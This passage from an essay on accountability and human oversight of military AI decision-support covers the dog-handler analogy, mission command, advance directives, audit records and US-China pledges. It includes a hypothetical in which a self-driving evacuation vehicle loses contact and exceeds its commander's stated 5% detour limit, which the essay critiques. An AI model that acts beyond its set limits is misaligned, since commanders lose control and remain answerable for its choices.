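Where a person does supervise the system, Wood thinks explanations can do harm. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a network produced nearly identical heatmaps to explain why a picture might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a transverse flute. Short explanations leave out subtle influences, while full ones take more time and technical training than soldiers have. Officers may also come to believe that anyone can operate a system that comes with explanations, and cut the training. Explainability would become a "check box" that allows a system to be used in battle without anyone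 who understands how it behaves.

Wood prefers familiarity, and gives the example of a dog called Buddy, who has six kinds of sniffing. Wood can tell at once whether Buddy has smelled food or is looking for something to roll in. A stranger who has read that Buddy sniffs faster when food is near still needs to know how fast he sniffs otherwise. Wood thinks explanations are valuable mainly to designers and troubleshooters, and FOI reached a similar conclusion about the techniques it reviewed.

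### Replies to Wood

Wood wrote mostly about weapons that act. The colonel's software gives advice, which a person always reads, so the point about unsupervised weapons does not apply to it. The point about time applies less to a staff that has a day to plan.

Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, speaking at the same session as Davison, had the same worry but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He said that users who can't explain how a system reached its advice are not properly engaged and may follow the advice blindly. He accepted that long explanations take too much time, and suggested short ones, or a display of the pros and cons of several options instead of a single answer. The experiments on automation bias provide little evidence that short explanations help, but showing several options with their drawbacks might work better because users can compare them.

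The most serious objection is legal. A commander's duties concern a particular target, but familiarity is only knowledge of how a system usually performs. An officer who has used the software for years may know that it does badly in dense towns, but neither that knowledge nor a heatmap reveals who is inside the warehouse. The colonel needs a recent image, the source of the claim about rockets and the evidence against it. The objection therefore counts against relying on familiarity alone, but it does not show that the colonel needs an account of the network's inner workings.

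Familiarity can also mislead. Patriot's operators knew their system and had learned to trust it, which was part of the problem. Unlike Buddy, who stays the same dog, a model can change between versions, so an officer's feel for one version may be wrong about the next.

Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if they miss more real targets. An army that wants to miss as few targets as possible would choose the opposite setting, and its officers would have more false alarms to catch. Wood's main point, that an explanation of the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsible use, still holds despite these objections. But it is a much weaker argument when applied to evidence, which a commander who acts on advice can hardly do without.

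### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, bases a method for organising people and AI on the comparison with combat dogs. The dogs are opaque and can disobey, but handlers can usually predict them and answer for their dogs' actions. Wood likewise treats the person working with an AI system as its "handler" rather than its user, and the method follows the system through four stages.

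Engineers may build explanations into a system, and Wood now accepts that these could help a handler who already knows the system well. They could also give the handler a false sense of security, and Wood leaves the question of which effect is stronger to experiments.

Future handlers join during training, while the AI is still learning. They see the data and the errors, and they try to trick or break the system. Wood compares an armed force that skips this stage by buying a finished product to someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey.

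During deployment, a superior can order the handler to carry out a task with the AI, but the handler must decide whether using it there would be lawful. If using the AI would put civilians at too much risk, the handler has to stop. Because making this judgement is explicitly the handler's job, the handler is responsible for what the AI does.

*Troubleshooting.* The handler helps to write the report after the mission, works with the technicians and has a say in any retraining.

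This would require far more training than most armed forces now plan, and tests designed to find failures rather than demonstrate success. Wood says less about records. At a minimum, a handler would need a list of the errors seen in training, the conditions that caused them and the changes in each new version.

Wood admits that the comparison with dogs fails in places. A frightened dog makes one mistake, while a fault in networked software can appear on many machines at once. AI is also vulnerable to poisoned data and electronic jamming, which do not affect dogs. Soldiers may also become too attached to their robots. One bomb-disposal soldier, in tears, asked a repair shop to put his robot "Scooby-Doo" back together, and another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. Wood suggests keeping the AI program separate from the vehicle, so that a handler who loses the vehicle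 still has the same AI partner.

Scale is the larger difficulty with advisory software, because a staff officer can't attend the training of a commercial language model that millions of people use. A headquarters could still appoint one or two people to test every new version against known cases and warn the rest of the staff. Those people would need the authority to stop others from using a version, because otherwise they would be blamed for its use without being able to prevent it.

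### Meaningful human command

In Western armies, commanders usually tell soldiers what to achieve and leave much of the method to them, an approach called mission command. Hepworth and colleagues want to apply it to machines. They argue that constant human control slows an autonomous system down and fails when an enemy jams the radio.

A fictional evacuation illustrates the proposal. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy air defences keep helicopters away, and the commander has a self-driving vehicle that the army trained, tested and certified for such missions months earlier. The commander states the mission's purpose, priorities and limits. The vehicle offers three routes: one fast but exposed, one partly covered, and one slow but hidden. The commander picks the partly covered route and orders the vehicle to report if its risk of detection rises above normal or if a detour would add more than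 5% to the journey time. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats the mission back so that the commander can spot any misunderstanding.

On the way, dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2% to 3%. This is within its limit, so it carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the request does not get through, so it takes the detour because the overall aim is to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour when it is already partly complete.

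Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, since a good sergeant would have done the same. But if the soldier had died during the detour, the commander would have had to answer for a choice outside the stated limit. They would say that the commander accepted this risk by delegating. That is fair only if the order said what the vehicle should do when it lost contact, and if testers had tried that situation.

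The idea of written directives comes from an earlier proposal by Devitt, which Hepworth and colleagues distinguish from their own. Devitt borrows from medicine, where patients write down which treatments they want in case they later can't decide. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, using simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people can follow each choice. The signed directive would describe the system and its operating conditions, the missions and limits the commander authorises, and the legal rules. It would also state what the manufacturer and the commander each answer for, and list the records the system must keep for later review.

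Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to achieve what patients wanted, because illnesses change and nobody can discuss every possibility. These directives carry more weight in law when the patient was well informed and had repeated conversations with experts. By the same standard, a directive that a commander signed after one briefing should carry little weight.

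Both versions would require commanders to train with the system and to reason well about probabilities, a skill Devitt suggests testing. Engineers would have to test how the machine behaves at its limits and after it loses contact. Investigators would need records of the orders, the machine's confirmation, every departure from the limits and every message, including those that failed to arrive.

Hepworth and colleagues think their approach could cover all military AI. A directive for the colonel's software might forbid recommending any building without an image of it from the past month, and require a second officer to review any recommended building near a school. These rules would settle part of the colonel's decision in advance and move part of the responsibility to whoever wrote them.

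### What an operator needs and what an investigator needs

The colonel needs a few facts that could change the decision, such as the age of the image, the source of the report about rockets and any evidence of civilians. An investigator may have months and needs almost everything, including facts that would have distracted the colonel, so a single display can't serve both well. When a ministry asks for "explainability" without saying for whom, a supplier may produce a long technical log that no operator reads, or a short summary that is useless to an investigator a year later.

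Because the law judges commanders on what they knew, investigators need to reconstruct what was on the screen as well as what was true. The most useful records would be

- the recommendation exactly as it appeared, with its time, score, rank and alternatives
- the version of the model and its settings
- the data it used, with the source and age of each item
- every warning, who received it and what they did about it
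- each person's actions, including which sources they opened and why they accepted, changed or rejected the advice
- the orders, limits and rules of engagement in force
- other information that people had, such as a lawyer's advice or a radio report
- the test results and known faults that the unit had received, and the training of the people involved
- what was later found at the target.

An investigator who has the model and the data can also rerun the software without the report about rockets to see whether that report changed the result, a test the colonel had no time to run.

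The log should also include advice that people rejected. If it shows that officers accepted 990 of 1,000 recommendations, an investigator can ask whether all 990 should have been accepted. The investigator can't judge that from a log of approvals alone. Time on screen is weak evidence of careful review, because an officer who knows the system records it can leave the page open without reading it.

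Because clicks do not show reasoning, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, propose "narrative audits" to record a commander's reasoning. They also want command records that log bias, with a fallback that does not depend on digital systems. A written reason would be most valuable if the commander recorded it before seeing the software's advice, because an investigator could then see whether the advice changed the commander's mind. This is practical when planning a campaign, but not when an officer must respond to a truck approaching the gate.

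### The Red Cross, REAIM and the United Nations

The ICRC wants new international rules for autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that select and attack people. For decision-support software, Davison advised in 2023 starting from existing law. Davison said armed forces should test a system and learn its limits, check its output against other information, and give users enough time and context to make the judgements the law requires. Otherwise a person becomes a "rubber stamp" for decisions that end someone's life. Davison left open whether decision support will eventually need its own rules.

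He was speaking at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, attended by more than 2,000 people from 100 countries. REAIM covers military AI in general, including software like the colonel's, but its documents are not binding. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China signed.

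The UN talks have more legal weight but a narrower subject, lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts holds them under a treaty on conventional weapons. One of the group's 2019 principles is that interaction between people and machines should ensure compliance with international law, and this could apply equally well to advisory software. The group has since moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. The new wording is more flexible and probably harder to enforce, since a government can argue about the context.

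The colonel's software would fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons because the colonel chose the target. A country could therefore comply with such a treaty by having a person approve every recommendation, even if each approval took only a few seconds. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly began a separate discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Advisory systems fall within its scope, but it is at a much earlier stage than the discussion of autonomous weapons.

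### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Bessent did not define "major", so the limit might not cover a single strike on a warehouse.

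China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). That statement extends beyond military decisions but contains no specific promise about them. "Control" is a stronger word than "involved", since an officer who accepts every recommendation is involved but may not be in control. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

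Xi and President Biden had already made a narrower commitment in 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. That pledge is easier to interpret because it concerns one kind of decision, made by very few people. Conventional targeting involves thousands of decisions, and neither country can observe how long the other's officers spend on them.

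In September 2026, China and the US took a more practical step by agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an American crew fired on a Chinese ship because software had mislabelled it, Washington could use the channel to say quickly that it was a mistake. Beijing would have more reason to believe this if the Americans could show what the crew had seen on their screen.
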